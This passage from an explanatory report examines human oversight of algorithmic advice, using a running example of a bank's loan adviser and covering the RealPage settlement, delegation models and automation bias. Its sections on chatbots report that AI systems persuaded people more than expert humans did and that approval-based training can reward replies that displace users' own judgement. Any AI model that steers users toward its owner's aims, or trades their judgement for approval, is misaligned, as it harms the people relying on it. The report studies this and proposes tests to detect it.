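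The department alleged that two of RealPage's products used landlords' confidential data, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy, to recommend rents to their competitors. It also alleged that RealPage designed these products to align landlords' prices, and that both RealPage and the landlords knew this. They said "a rising tide" raises all ships to explain how the software would move prices.

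Some of the alleged alignment came from rules called guardrails, which overrode the model's ordinary calculation. The software took a price floor and ceiling from competitors' data. According to the complaint, it never recommended a rent below the floor but could recommend one above the ceiling. Suppose the floor is $1,400 and the ceiling is $1,800, and the model calculates $1,300 in a weak month and $1,900 in a strong one. The software raises the $1,300 to $1,400 and leaves the $1,900 unchanged, so the average recommendation rises from $1,600 to $1,650 without any change in demand.

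Recommendations can align rents only if landlords accept them, so the settlement limits how RealPage can influence acceptance. RealPage may not prevent or hinder landlords from rejecting a recommended rent, require them to accept one, or offer them any incentive to accept. Landlords must also be able to configure the auto-accept feature themselves, which puts recommended rents into effect automatically. The department says these terms address the complaint's allegations about aligned prices and promote independent decisions by landlords.

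The case is an unusual kind of steering because the landlords may have wanted what the software gave them. A landlord who raises the rent risks losing tenants to a cheaper building nearby, but the risk is smaller if that building's owner follows the same model. He therefore gains when his rivals follow their recommendations as well as when he follows his own. The designer's interests conflict with those of the tenants, who take no part in the decision.

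RealPage rejects the government's description of its software. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* quotes the company's side as complaining of "a great deal of misinformation" about the product. According to Common Dreams, RealPage stressed that the settlement includes no financial penalty or admission of guilt, and said that the terms "bless the legality" of changes it had already made or planned. The year before the settlement, it had begun letting customers remove nonpublic data from the calculation. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called the settlement a sham and argued that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing.

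Under the settlement, RealPage generally may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it calculates a recommendation. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The software must also let prices fall below the floor by the same percentage as it lets them rise above the ceiling, and each landlord sets the maximum. These terms remove much of what pushed landlords towards a common price. But a landlord may still set broad limits for the auto-accept feature and stop reviewing recommendations.

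The inspection terms may be the most useful part of the judgment for someone checking objectives. On request, RealPage must give the government documents describing how it trains the software and how the software sets prices, including any changes, and must let the government inspect the code. A monitor selected by the government and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, with a possible 18-month extension. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

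A judge in North Carolina has approved the settlement, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (18 May 2026) and WSOC-TV. The judge had already approved a separate settlement with the landlord Greystar in March (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a final judgment covering another landlord, LivCor. Because RealPage settled, no trial tested the claim that its software aligned rents.

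### How persuasive chatbots are

A chatbot can give the loan manager reasons, answer his objections and keep trying to persuade him. Whether this is dangerous depends on whether chatbots can change people's minds, whether anything rewards them for doing so, and whether they steer people in ordinary use. The evidence on the first question is much better than on the other two.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders across four experiments and almost 19,000 conversations. The preprint, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, came out in June, and they have since added a follow-up. In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A comparison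 group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

Random members of the public moved people by 4.7 points more than the neutral chat did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3 points after paid preparation and with cash prizes on offer. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

The AI probably did better than the debaters because it gave more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to about 55 words per reply and made it wait as long as a human would, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how to beat it. Limiting a chatbot's replies might therefore be an easy safeguard, though the experiment changed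 length and speed together and doesn't show which mattered more.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion, and people who had received more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. A manager therefore cannot count on noticing when a fluent adviser misleads him.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

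Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This fading is less reassuring for a loan or a court case than for an election, because the adviser's influence only has to last until the decision-maker signs.

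The participants were online volunteers who talked to strangers, mostly about politics. A loan manager knows his field and sees hundreds of files, which may make him harder to persuade. The AI's advantage over humans was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The researchers told these systems to persuade, so the results don't show that a chatbot would do so unasked.

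### What rewards a chatbot for influence

Training a chatbot on user approval may reward it for steering. Developers often collect people's ratings of a chatbot's replies, train a *preference model* to predict them, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. The ratings mostly capture what people like at the time, which may differ from what they would want later.

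Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined this using conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. They looked for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning those that could distort the user's picture of reality, replace her moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead her to hand over decisions that depend on her values. Among conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

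They also tested a preference model that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On invented prompts, it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more disempowerment potential, so it did not reliably discourage such replies. A chatbot trained on approval could therefore learn to tell people what to do because people like being told.

This is evidence of an incentive but not of its effect. People who leave ratings may differ from other users, and the conversations they rate highly may differ in other ways. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that users may simply want to defer. To measure the effect, a developer could train two copies of a chatbot, one with user ratings in its objective and one without, and compare how often each gives one-sided advice to the same people. The developer should also check whether the copies treat easily influenced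 users differently, because a few such users could supply most of the reward and averages might hide the problem.

The owner's instructions can supply an incentive more directly. In the donation experiment, a benign example, researchers instructed a general-purpose chatbot to raise money for one organisation, and it got people to give more of their own money. A company could instead instruct the same chatbot to favour a sponsor's payment insurance whenever a customer asks about loans. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies that build such systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even without instructions from the businesses that use them.

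### What happens in ordinary conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude, using software that summarises and classifies conversations without showing them to researchers. Severe potential for disempowerment most often involved distorting the user's view of reality, and this form appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher in personal matters such as relationships than in technical work. Signs of severe vulnerability in the user appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations and tended to accompany more disempowerment.

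In some conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more, the chatbot wrote complete romantic messages and advised users when to send them, and users appeared to copy them word for word. Other users asked it for permission to make everyday decisions. A few later regretted messages it had drafted and felt they had not been themselves. In the separate feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the chatbot, its users or the people leaving feedback had changed.

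These numbers mostly measure potential, since researchers rarely see what a user does after a conversation. They come from one company's consumer product, so they may not apply to a chatbot that a bank has set up for its staff. They also don't measure steering, which requires that the user's decision serve an aim of the chatbot or its owner. A user who asks for a script and sends it has let the chatbot control her decision, but nothing in the data shows that the decision served such an aim.

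A test for steering has to change the incentive and keep everything else the same. A bank that worries about the sponsored insurance could ask the vendor for two versions of the chatbot, identical except that one has the instruction to favour the sponsor. It would put the same customer questions to both many times and count how often each recommends the insurance and how often each mentions the price or a cheaper alternative. A difference would show that the instruction changes the advice. To find out whether it also changes decisions, the bank would have to randomly assign staff or test customers to the two versions and compare what they choose. The test is harder if the preference comes from training, because a version without it may not exist. The bank could then offer the chatbot two products with identical terms, swap the sponsor's name between them, and see whether the chatbot recommends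 whichever product carries the name.

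## Choosing which cases the human decides and what he is shown

A bank that is satisfied with its adviser's objective still has to decide whether to let the adviser settle some applications by itself and leave the others to the loan manager. For the applications he decides, the bank also has to choose whether to show him everything the adviser has worked out or only part of it.

### When it pays to let the human decide

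Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, studies these two choices together. In the model, an organisation designs an algorithm whose prediction everyone can see. After each prediction, the organisation either acts directly or hands the decision to a human, who knows something the algorithm doesn't but has somewhat different aims. The organisation never sees his private information, but it knows how informative that information tends to be and how his aims differ from its own. The human draws correct conclusions from everything he learns.

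Suppose the bank gains 0.6 if a struggling firm it lends to recovers and loses 0.4 if the firm fails. A loan to a firm with a chance *p* of recovery is then worth *p* − 0.4 to the bank, so it wants to lend whenever *p* is above 0.4. The manager minds failures more and approves a loan only when *p* is above 0.6. The adviser estimates one firm's chance of recovery at 0.5. If the bank approves that loan without asking the manager, its expected gain is 0.10.

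Suppose the manager's knowledge of the firm will move the estimate to 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. He refuses the loan at 0.3 and approves it at 0.7, as the bank would if it knew what he knows. Half the time the bank makes a loan worth 0.3, so it can expect 0.15 and should let him decide.

Now suppose that his information is weaker and moves the estimate to 0.45 with probability 0.75 or to 0.65 with probability 0.25. He approves only at 0.65, so the bank makes a loan worth 0.25 a quarter of the time, for an expected value of 0.0625. The bank would do better to approve the loan itself, since it would lend at either estimate.

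Xu proves that this holds generally. Handing over the decision helps only if the human's information can lead to two different decisions, both of which the organisation would endorse if it had that information. His possible estimates must therefore lie on either side of the range where he and the organisation disagree, here 0.4 to 0.6. This also rules out cases where the prediction is already close to 0 or 1. If the adviser gives a firm a 0.95 chance, the manager would need extraordinary news to lower his estimate below 0.4.

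The human's information can improve a decision only if the algorithm lacks it. A manager who marks a firm down for late payments that already lowered its score is counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own knowledge, although both rest partly on the same evidence. In the model, the amount of overlap helps determine whether the AI improves or impairs their decisions.

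A better-informed manager can also be worse for the bank. Suppose the adviser gives a firm a chance of 0.7, so the bank can expect to gain 0.30 by lending. A manager who knows little will revise the chance to 0.65 or 0.75 and approve the loan either way. One who knows more will revise it to 0.55 or 0.85 with equal probability and refuse at 0.55, which lowers the bank's expected gain to 0.225. If he knows enough to revise it to 0.3 or 0.9, the expected gain rises to 0.33. A bank that can choose when to involve him can avoid the loss in the second case by making the decision itself, but a bank that must leave every decision to him can't.

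### When a more informative adviser makes decisions worse

Suppose the bank has 100 firms whose average chance of recovery is 0.5, and the manager's information is as good as in the first example. He gets favourable news about 70 per cent of the firms that will recover and 30 per cent of those that will fail. Without an adviser, he decides all 100 cases and the bank can expect 15 in total.

The bank then acquires an adviser that separates the firms into 50 with a chance of 0.65 and 50 with a chance of 0.35. The bank approves the better 50 itself, for an expected 12.5. The other 50 get no loans, because even favourable news now raises the manager's estimate for them only to 0.56, where the bank would like to lend but he refuses. The bank therefore expects 2.5 less than it did without the adviser, even though the adviser's information is true. It cannot avoid this loss by ignoring the scores,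 because the manager sees them too.

A less informative adviser would do better. Suppose it puts ten of the better firms in the low group, which then has 60 firms with an average chance of 0.40. If the manager gets favourable news about one of these firms, his estimate rises to 0.61 and he approves it. The bank can expect 10 from the 40 firms it approves itself and about 5.8 from the 60 he decides. This is a form of Bayesian persuasion, in which the low score is kept just high enough for the manager to act on good news.

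Xu finds that when withholding information helps, the best adviser usually gives the strongest evidence it can in one direction and weaker evidence in the other. But an adviser that is accurate enough should report all its information, because the bank and the manager agree about nearly certain cases.

Advice can also do harm when nobody's aims conflict. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a person who gets AI advice and then decides how much further investigation is worth the effort. Advice never makes her final decisions worse on average if there are only two possibilities, such as ill or healthy, but it can if there are three. In their example, a treatment greatly helps severely ill patients, slightly helps low-risk ones and harms a third group. Without advice, the doctor orders tests. Advice can make her confident enough to skip them, even though they would have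 improved her decision. More informative advice may at first increase this harm, before it becomes good enough to replace the tests.

Xu warns policymakers that always requiring a human to decide can lead to worse decisions than acting on the prediction, and that the most informative algorithm can be worse than none. The proofs show that such cases exist whenever the two sides' aims differ and the human's information is never conclusive, but not how common they are. Xu suggests that these cases may explain why people and algorithms so often do badly together, but the human in the model weighs all the evidence correctly, which real people often don't.

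### Worse by whose standard

In these results, "worse" means worse for whoever designs the algorithm. For example, take the firm with a chance of 0.5 and the manager with the weaker information. He values a loan at *p* − 0.6, so he counts the bank's approval as a loss of 0.10. If he decides, he can expect a gain of 0.0125. Requiring a human decision therefore harms the bank's interests and serves his, and the model does not establish which cut-off is right.

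As with steering, a lot depends on who has the authority to choose the aims. A legislature that requires a human judge because it distrusts the aims built into the software may want decisions that score worse by the software's measure. Xu's result counts against such a rule only if decisions also get worse by the law's own aims. That can happen, for example when a judge detains people for reasons the law forbids, because his aims then conflict with the law's as well as the software's.

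Xu treats Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring the human to decide every case. That is a strong reading, since the article requires that people be able to override a system, which a bank could allow without having them decide every case.

The case for withholding information is even weaker when a human is accountable for the result. The manager in the example has to sign refusals based on a score that his employer deliberately blurred. Xu leaves open whether users would detect that an adviser was withholding information and stop trusting it.

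### Letting the machine decide the confident cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested several arrangements on about 1,500 Americans, recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw the probability that it was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o and then calibrated. They could search the web, earned a bonus for each correct answer, and learned the truth after every statement.

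When the AI's estimate was 0.5, participants were right 62 per cent of the time, so their judgement clearly helped. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design five arrangements, which they tested on new participants. For comparison, the AI alone would have been right about 73.3 per cent of the time.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct decisions |
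|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No estimate for the statement | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| The AI decides when confident, people otherwise | The AI's estimate | 74.9% |
| The AI decides when confident, people otherwise | No estimate for the statement | 74.7% |

The best arrangement beat both people alone and the AI alone, mainly because it divided the statements between them. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made no detectable difference. The abstract of an earlier experiment with radiologists, quoted by Marginal Revolution, reports a similar result. Unless the radiologists' mistakes in using the AI could be corrected, it was best to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with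 AI help.

People did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident because they gave too much weight to their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants overrated their own information but gave the AI's about the right weight, so urging people to trust the software more might not address the problem. Participants also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when its rating favoured neither answer, but this only slightly affected the quality of their evidence.

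Xu's model also sends the uncertain cases to the human, but there the organisation keeps the confident ones because its goals may differ from the human's. In the experiment, everyone wanted the right answer, and automation made up for people's errors in weighing evidence. If people had correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, they would have done at least as well as the AI alone, and there would have been nothing to gain from automating.

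A bank should be careful about copying this arrangement. A bank manager may know that the local factory is about to close, whereas the people in the experiment were judging whether Wikipedia statements were true and had no comparable local knowledge. If the adviser approves every applicant above some score, the manager never sees the files in which he would have noticed a problem. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were able to catch some scores that came from faulty data only because they still looked at those cases. In Europe, the bank would also have to give applicants the protections in Article 22 of the GDPR when it decided their cases automatically.

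The division should change as the technology improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would still leave people a substantial but much smaller share of the statements, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They calculated this from how the earlier participants behaved, and nobody has tested it on new ones.

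### What each kind of advice leaves to the human

Even if the manager decides a case, the form of the advice affects how much of the decision is his.

| Form of advice | What the human still does | How a designer could steer him |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Adds what he knows and applies his own cut-off | Distort the number |
| Recommended action | Accepts or overrules it | Choose the cut-off behind it |
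| Highlighted facts | Estimates the chance himself and decides | Leave out inconvenient facts |
| Set of options | Chooses among them | Leave out options |

A recommended action gives him the least information. If the bank's software recommends approval for every firm above 0.4, the manager with the cut-off of 0.6 cannot tell whether a firm's chance is 0.45 or 0.95. If he saw the scores, he would refuse the first and approve the second. Without them, he has to accept the bank's cut-off or assess the firm himself from its file. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a two-way signal like this is best for getting people to follow the AI, while full disclosure is best for accuracy in the cases people decide. A buyer of a product that shows only "approve" or "refuse" might therefore ask the vendor whether it wanted people to follow the AI or to decide accurately.

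In the experiment, showing three levels worked as well as showing exact estimates, which is useful for a busy manager. But Agarwal and colleagues presented each level as a number (24, 57 or 81 per cent), so the result may not carry over to red, yellow and green labels. Whoever sets the boundaries between the levels also has some influence over the decisions, as Kentucky's legislature did when it chose which defendants to recommend for release. The designer can also show nothing for the middle level, which is the remedy for costly disagreement discussed earlier.

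An algorithm that highlights facts leaves more of the work to the manager. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* tests highlighting in a simulation with data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated reader estimates each home's price and other characteristics from the facts the algorithm reveals. The error is 1 if the reader sees no facts. Showing the same ten facts about every home reduces it to 0.39, and choosing the ten most useful facts for each home reduces it to 0.16. Showing all 43 facts gives an error of 0.24, which is worse than showing the ten chosen for each home.

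More facts can mislead a reader who takes them at face value. Suppose a third of applicants have missed a payment, another third have lost their job and the rest have neither problem. The algorithm shows a manager that one applicant has not missed a payment. He correctly rules out the first group, so his estimate of the chance that she has lost her job rises from a third to a half. If she has neither problem, his overall picture of her is now less accurate than if he had seen nothing. A more suspicious manager would reason that the algorithm would have pointed out a lost job, and conclude that she has neither problem. A scheme that relies on this reasoning can fail badly with people who don't do it, so the paper recommends designing for the reader who takes facts at face value.

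The simulation assumes that the designer and the reader want the same thing. A bank that wanted more approvals could highlight an applicant's steady job but not her two defaults. Each highlighted fact would be true, and the manager could find the defaults by reading the rest of the file, so highlighting is easier to check than a score, provided he has time to do so.

The designer can let the human choose from a limited set of options, which economists call a *delegation set*. Suppose the manager always wants an interest rate two points higher than the bank would choose if it knew what he knows, and the bank's choice would be between 6 and 10 per cent. A ceiling of 10 per cent prevents his highest rates but lets him use his knowledge below it. If the limit is binding, he cannot go beyond it even when he has an excellent reason. If the set is only a shortlist, he can choose an option outside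 it, but he has to think of that option himself.

### Do people and machines do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The same researchers' 2024 review, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern (0.64 better than people alone and 0.23 worse than the better of the two). The new review relied on AI agents to find and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

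The averages combine tasks with very different results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the 2024 review, which covered 106 experiments. Combining humans with AI reduced performance on decisions and improved it on creating content. Combinations tended to beat both partners when the human was better than the AI alone, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. A bank whose adviser already predicts defaults better than its manager is therefore in the situation where combinations have usually done worse than the AI alone.

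Dividing the work between people and AI seems to help. Vaccaro and colleagues measured combined performance against that of the better partner alone, and found better results when each partner handled different parts of a task. This fits the fact-checking experiment, but the finding comes from comparing different studies, which may also differ in other ways.

The experiments may understate how well people work with an AI when they have time to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, and only ten papers included feedback on whether participants had been right. When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better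 of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although this figure rests on only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback.

Feedback is unlikely to be enough by itself. The fact-checkers were told after each statement whether it was true, and those who saw the AI's estimate and decided every case themselves still did slightly worse than the AI. A loan manager learns only from the loans he approved, and much more slowly, since a default may take years.

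Of the 1,955 results in the newer review, only 171 came with a test of the AI alone. Without that test, a bank could see its manager improve with the adviser and not notice that the adviser would have done better alone. When the bank tests its managers on closed files, it should therefore test the adviser alone on the same files, separately for confident and uncertain scores. It must first decide whether to judge mistakes by its own cut-off or the manager's.

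## Giving the decision-maker the conditions to disagree

After the bank decides which applications go to the loan manager, he needs a real chance to reach a different answer from the adviser's. That takes time, information of his own, competence, regular practice, and the authority to depart from the advice without being penalized. The bank might fail to provide any of these, even if its written procedure promises them.

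### Time to read the file

Suppose the manager has to sign 300 decisions in a 480-minute day, and each file takes 10 minutes to read. Whatever the procedure requires, he can read at most 48 files, or 16 per cent, and that leaves no time for the other 252. If he needs half a minute to open and sign each file he doesn't read, he can read only 34. The bank would need seven managers to read all 300 files.

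Suppose also that the adviser is wrong about 15 of the 300 applicants. If the manager picks 48 files at random, he will open two or three of those 15 on average, and the other errors will stand however good his judgement is. He could read the files where the adviser's confidence is lowest, but then nobody would check the mistakes it makes with high confidence. If he divides the day equally among all 300 files, he has 96 seconds for each. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data-protection authority, reports that people with very little time to decide stay close to an algorithm's suggestion. The legal duties of oversight described earlier set no minimum time per case, so the bank has to do this calculation itself.

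The bank can use its own records to check whether managers have too little time for reviews. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest two warning signs: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complicated cases take no longer than simple ones. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to satisfy the measure. For example, a manager who knows that the bank times his reviews can leave a file open without reading it.

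### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias leads people to overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it, or to follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. The manager might miss a forged payslip in a file with a good score, or refuse an applicant with a bad score although her bank statements show that she can easily afford the loan. Experts make these mistakes too, according to earlier research cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026).

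*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience therefore gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions. The figures can't be used to predict error rates in practice, because few hospitals would knowingly use a product that was wrong so often.

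*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found much less automation bias among the more advanced trainees, though it was too small to measure the difference well. The bank's tests on closed files, described earlier, can also show how competent a manager is, if the bank checks the decisions he makes without a score against what happened to the loans. If he does badly, the right to override the adviser is of little use to him.

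Barot describes another study, in which two groups of doctors received advice labelled "AI" or "human", although all of it came from humans. The more expert doctors thought less of the advice labelled "AI", but the quality of the advice affected their diagnoses whichever label it had. Barot suggests that people may follow advice because they haven't yet made up their own minds, rather than because they particularly respect machines.

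### When further checking no longer seems worthwhile

People may also check less because advice makes further checking less valuable to them. In Chen and colleagues' treatment example from the last section, skipping the tests makes sense for the doctor but leaves her patients worse off.

Of every 100 patients, 10 are severely ill, 30 are at low risk, and treatment would harm the other 60. Treating a patient is worth 3 if he is severely ill, 1 if he is at low risk, and −3 if it harms him. Without advice, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests, and her decisions are worth 36.4 in total. Subtracting 24.4 for the effort of testing leaves her with 12.

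Now an AI correctly identifies the 10 severely ill patients. She treats them and leaves the other 90 alone, because the remaining benefit no longer justifies the effort of testing. She is much better off, with a total of 30 instead of 12, but the value of her decisions has fallen by 17.6 per cent because she no longer finds any of the low-risk patients whom treatment would have helped.

Advice does no such harm on average when there are only two possibilities, such as repayment and default. But this guarantee assumes the manager draws the right conclusions from what he knows, which the radiologists often failed to do. It also no longer holds if he has to distinguish fraud from ordinary bad luck, because he then faces three possibilities.

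The doctor would still run the tests if she saw the AI's result only after choosing how much to investigate, unless she had learned to expect a result and cut back in advance. The bank can check for this loss of effort by comparing how often managers open supporting documents or phone an employer before and after it introduces the adviser. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that a reviewer who doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise has probably stopped reviewing.

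### Information of his own

Reading more helps the manager only if the adviser did not produce all of the material. A summary by the same model doesn't provide an independent check, because one misread payslip can distort both the summary and the score. Gan and Gan point out that a human reviewer and a second model may also share a source of error, such as incorrect reference material.

People can also lose their independent knowledge. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, who used the term "borgs" for people who had worked with an AI and, without noticing, lost the knowledge that the AI lacked. The manager who used to know about the factory closure may stop talking to local employers once every file comes with a score.

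The bank could check whether this is happening by asking managers to note any fact they used that the adviser did not have. If the notes are always empty, or only repeat late payments that already lowered the score, the managers are adding little information. Their decisions could still differ from the adviser's because they have different aims.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make the manager record his own decision before he sees the score. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and pause to consider alternative diagnoses.

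*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did. But people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

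In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether judging a case before seeing the AI's answer helps when the AI starts to fail. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. All had read beforehand that the AI was 96 per cent accurate in testing.

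The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that it was right in 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, then in 60, 50 and 0 per cent of the three blocks that followed. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. They clearly didn't follow the AI blindly, or they would have got everything wrong in the last block. But in each of the last three blocks, they did worse than physicians working without the AI.

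The study gives no reason to think that judging first helped. In the last block, physicians who judged first got 52 per cent right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65 per cent right. With only 24 people in each group, this gap has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it could be due to chance and doesn't establish that judging first did harm.

Among physicians who judged first, initial answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. These physicians had enough skill to do better than their final answers, but they switched from correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less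 reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

The experiment has important limits. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, and no patients were present. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so they cannot separate the effect of that mismatch from that of the AI's wrong answers. The AI also deteriorated within 40 cases, whereas a loan adviser might decline over months. A slower decline would give the manager more time to notice but make each change harder to see.

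The results suggest that the bank can instead keep the first judgement as a record of what the manager would have decided without the score, and compare it with the final decision. When the two differ, someone else could settle the case. Barot describes such an arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge independently and a third party resolves their disagreements, ideally without knowing which answer came from the AI. This requires a full reading of every file, so the manager with 300 files could not do it.

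### Explanations, confidence figures and training

Explanations help when they make a recommendation easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. If the adviser explains a low score with "three missed payments since March", the manager can check the payment record. But if the explanation is that the applicant's overall profile resembles that of past defaulters, he would more or less have to rebuild the model to check it.

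An explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often failed to improve, or got worse, after they saw a biased answer from a language model, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect. The reasoning may be unsound even when the answer is right. Barot describes a medical model that often chose the correct diagnosis but misinterpreted the images it was given, and so gave misleading justifications.

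Displaying the adviser's uncertainty should in principle show the manager which recommendations to check. Schlicker and colleagues recommend it, though they did not test it. Barot warns that confidence scores are not always reliable, even when the answers are correct. Even a well-calibrated score reflects only the data the adviser received. If a clerk typed an extra zero into an applicant's income, the adviser may be very confident in a recommendation based on the wrong figure. Accurate probabilities were also not enough in the fact-checking experiment described earlier.

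According to research cited by Gan and Gan, neither training nor instructions have prevented automation bias. But Barot describes a more specific method by Mozannar and colleagues, who taught people with examples of a model's successes and failures, including cases where it was confident and wrong. They became better at deciding when to leave a question to the model. The task was answering questions about short texts, so nobody knows how well this would work for loans. A bank could try it by showing managers past files in which the adviser was badly wrong, such as those of newly self-employed applicants. The bank would need new examples after each major update to the adviser.

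### The right to change the answer

Letting people change an algorithm's recommendations may make them more willing to use it without making them good at correcting it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 participants to predict other people's maths test results from short profiles. Participants could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The two estimates for each profile were almost identical, and participants knew that both sources were equally accurate on average.

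When participants had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary by the same researchers, adds that those who could adjust the estimate were more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall. A human check matters most when the error is large, yet participants were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did, they tended to change them by less.

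The participants were students at a technical university and had no special knowledge of the people they were judging. A loan manager with local contacts might do better. Still, a bank should not treat its staff's willingness to use an algorithm they can adjust as evidence that they are supervising it. A designer who wants people to accept a recommendation might even add an override button to make the algorithm more attractive.

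Decision-makers must also be able to use their right to override without facing the penalties discussed earlier. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets can make it rational to defer to the system, because questioning it takes time and brings the official little benefit. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and ensuring that the reviewer does not personally gain from approving the output. For example, a manager who earns a bonus for each loan he approves has little incentive to question a system that recommends too many.

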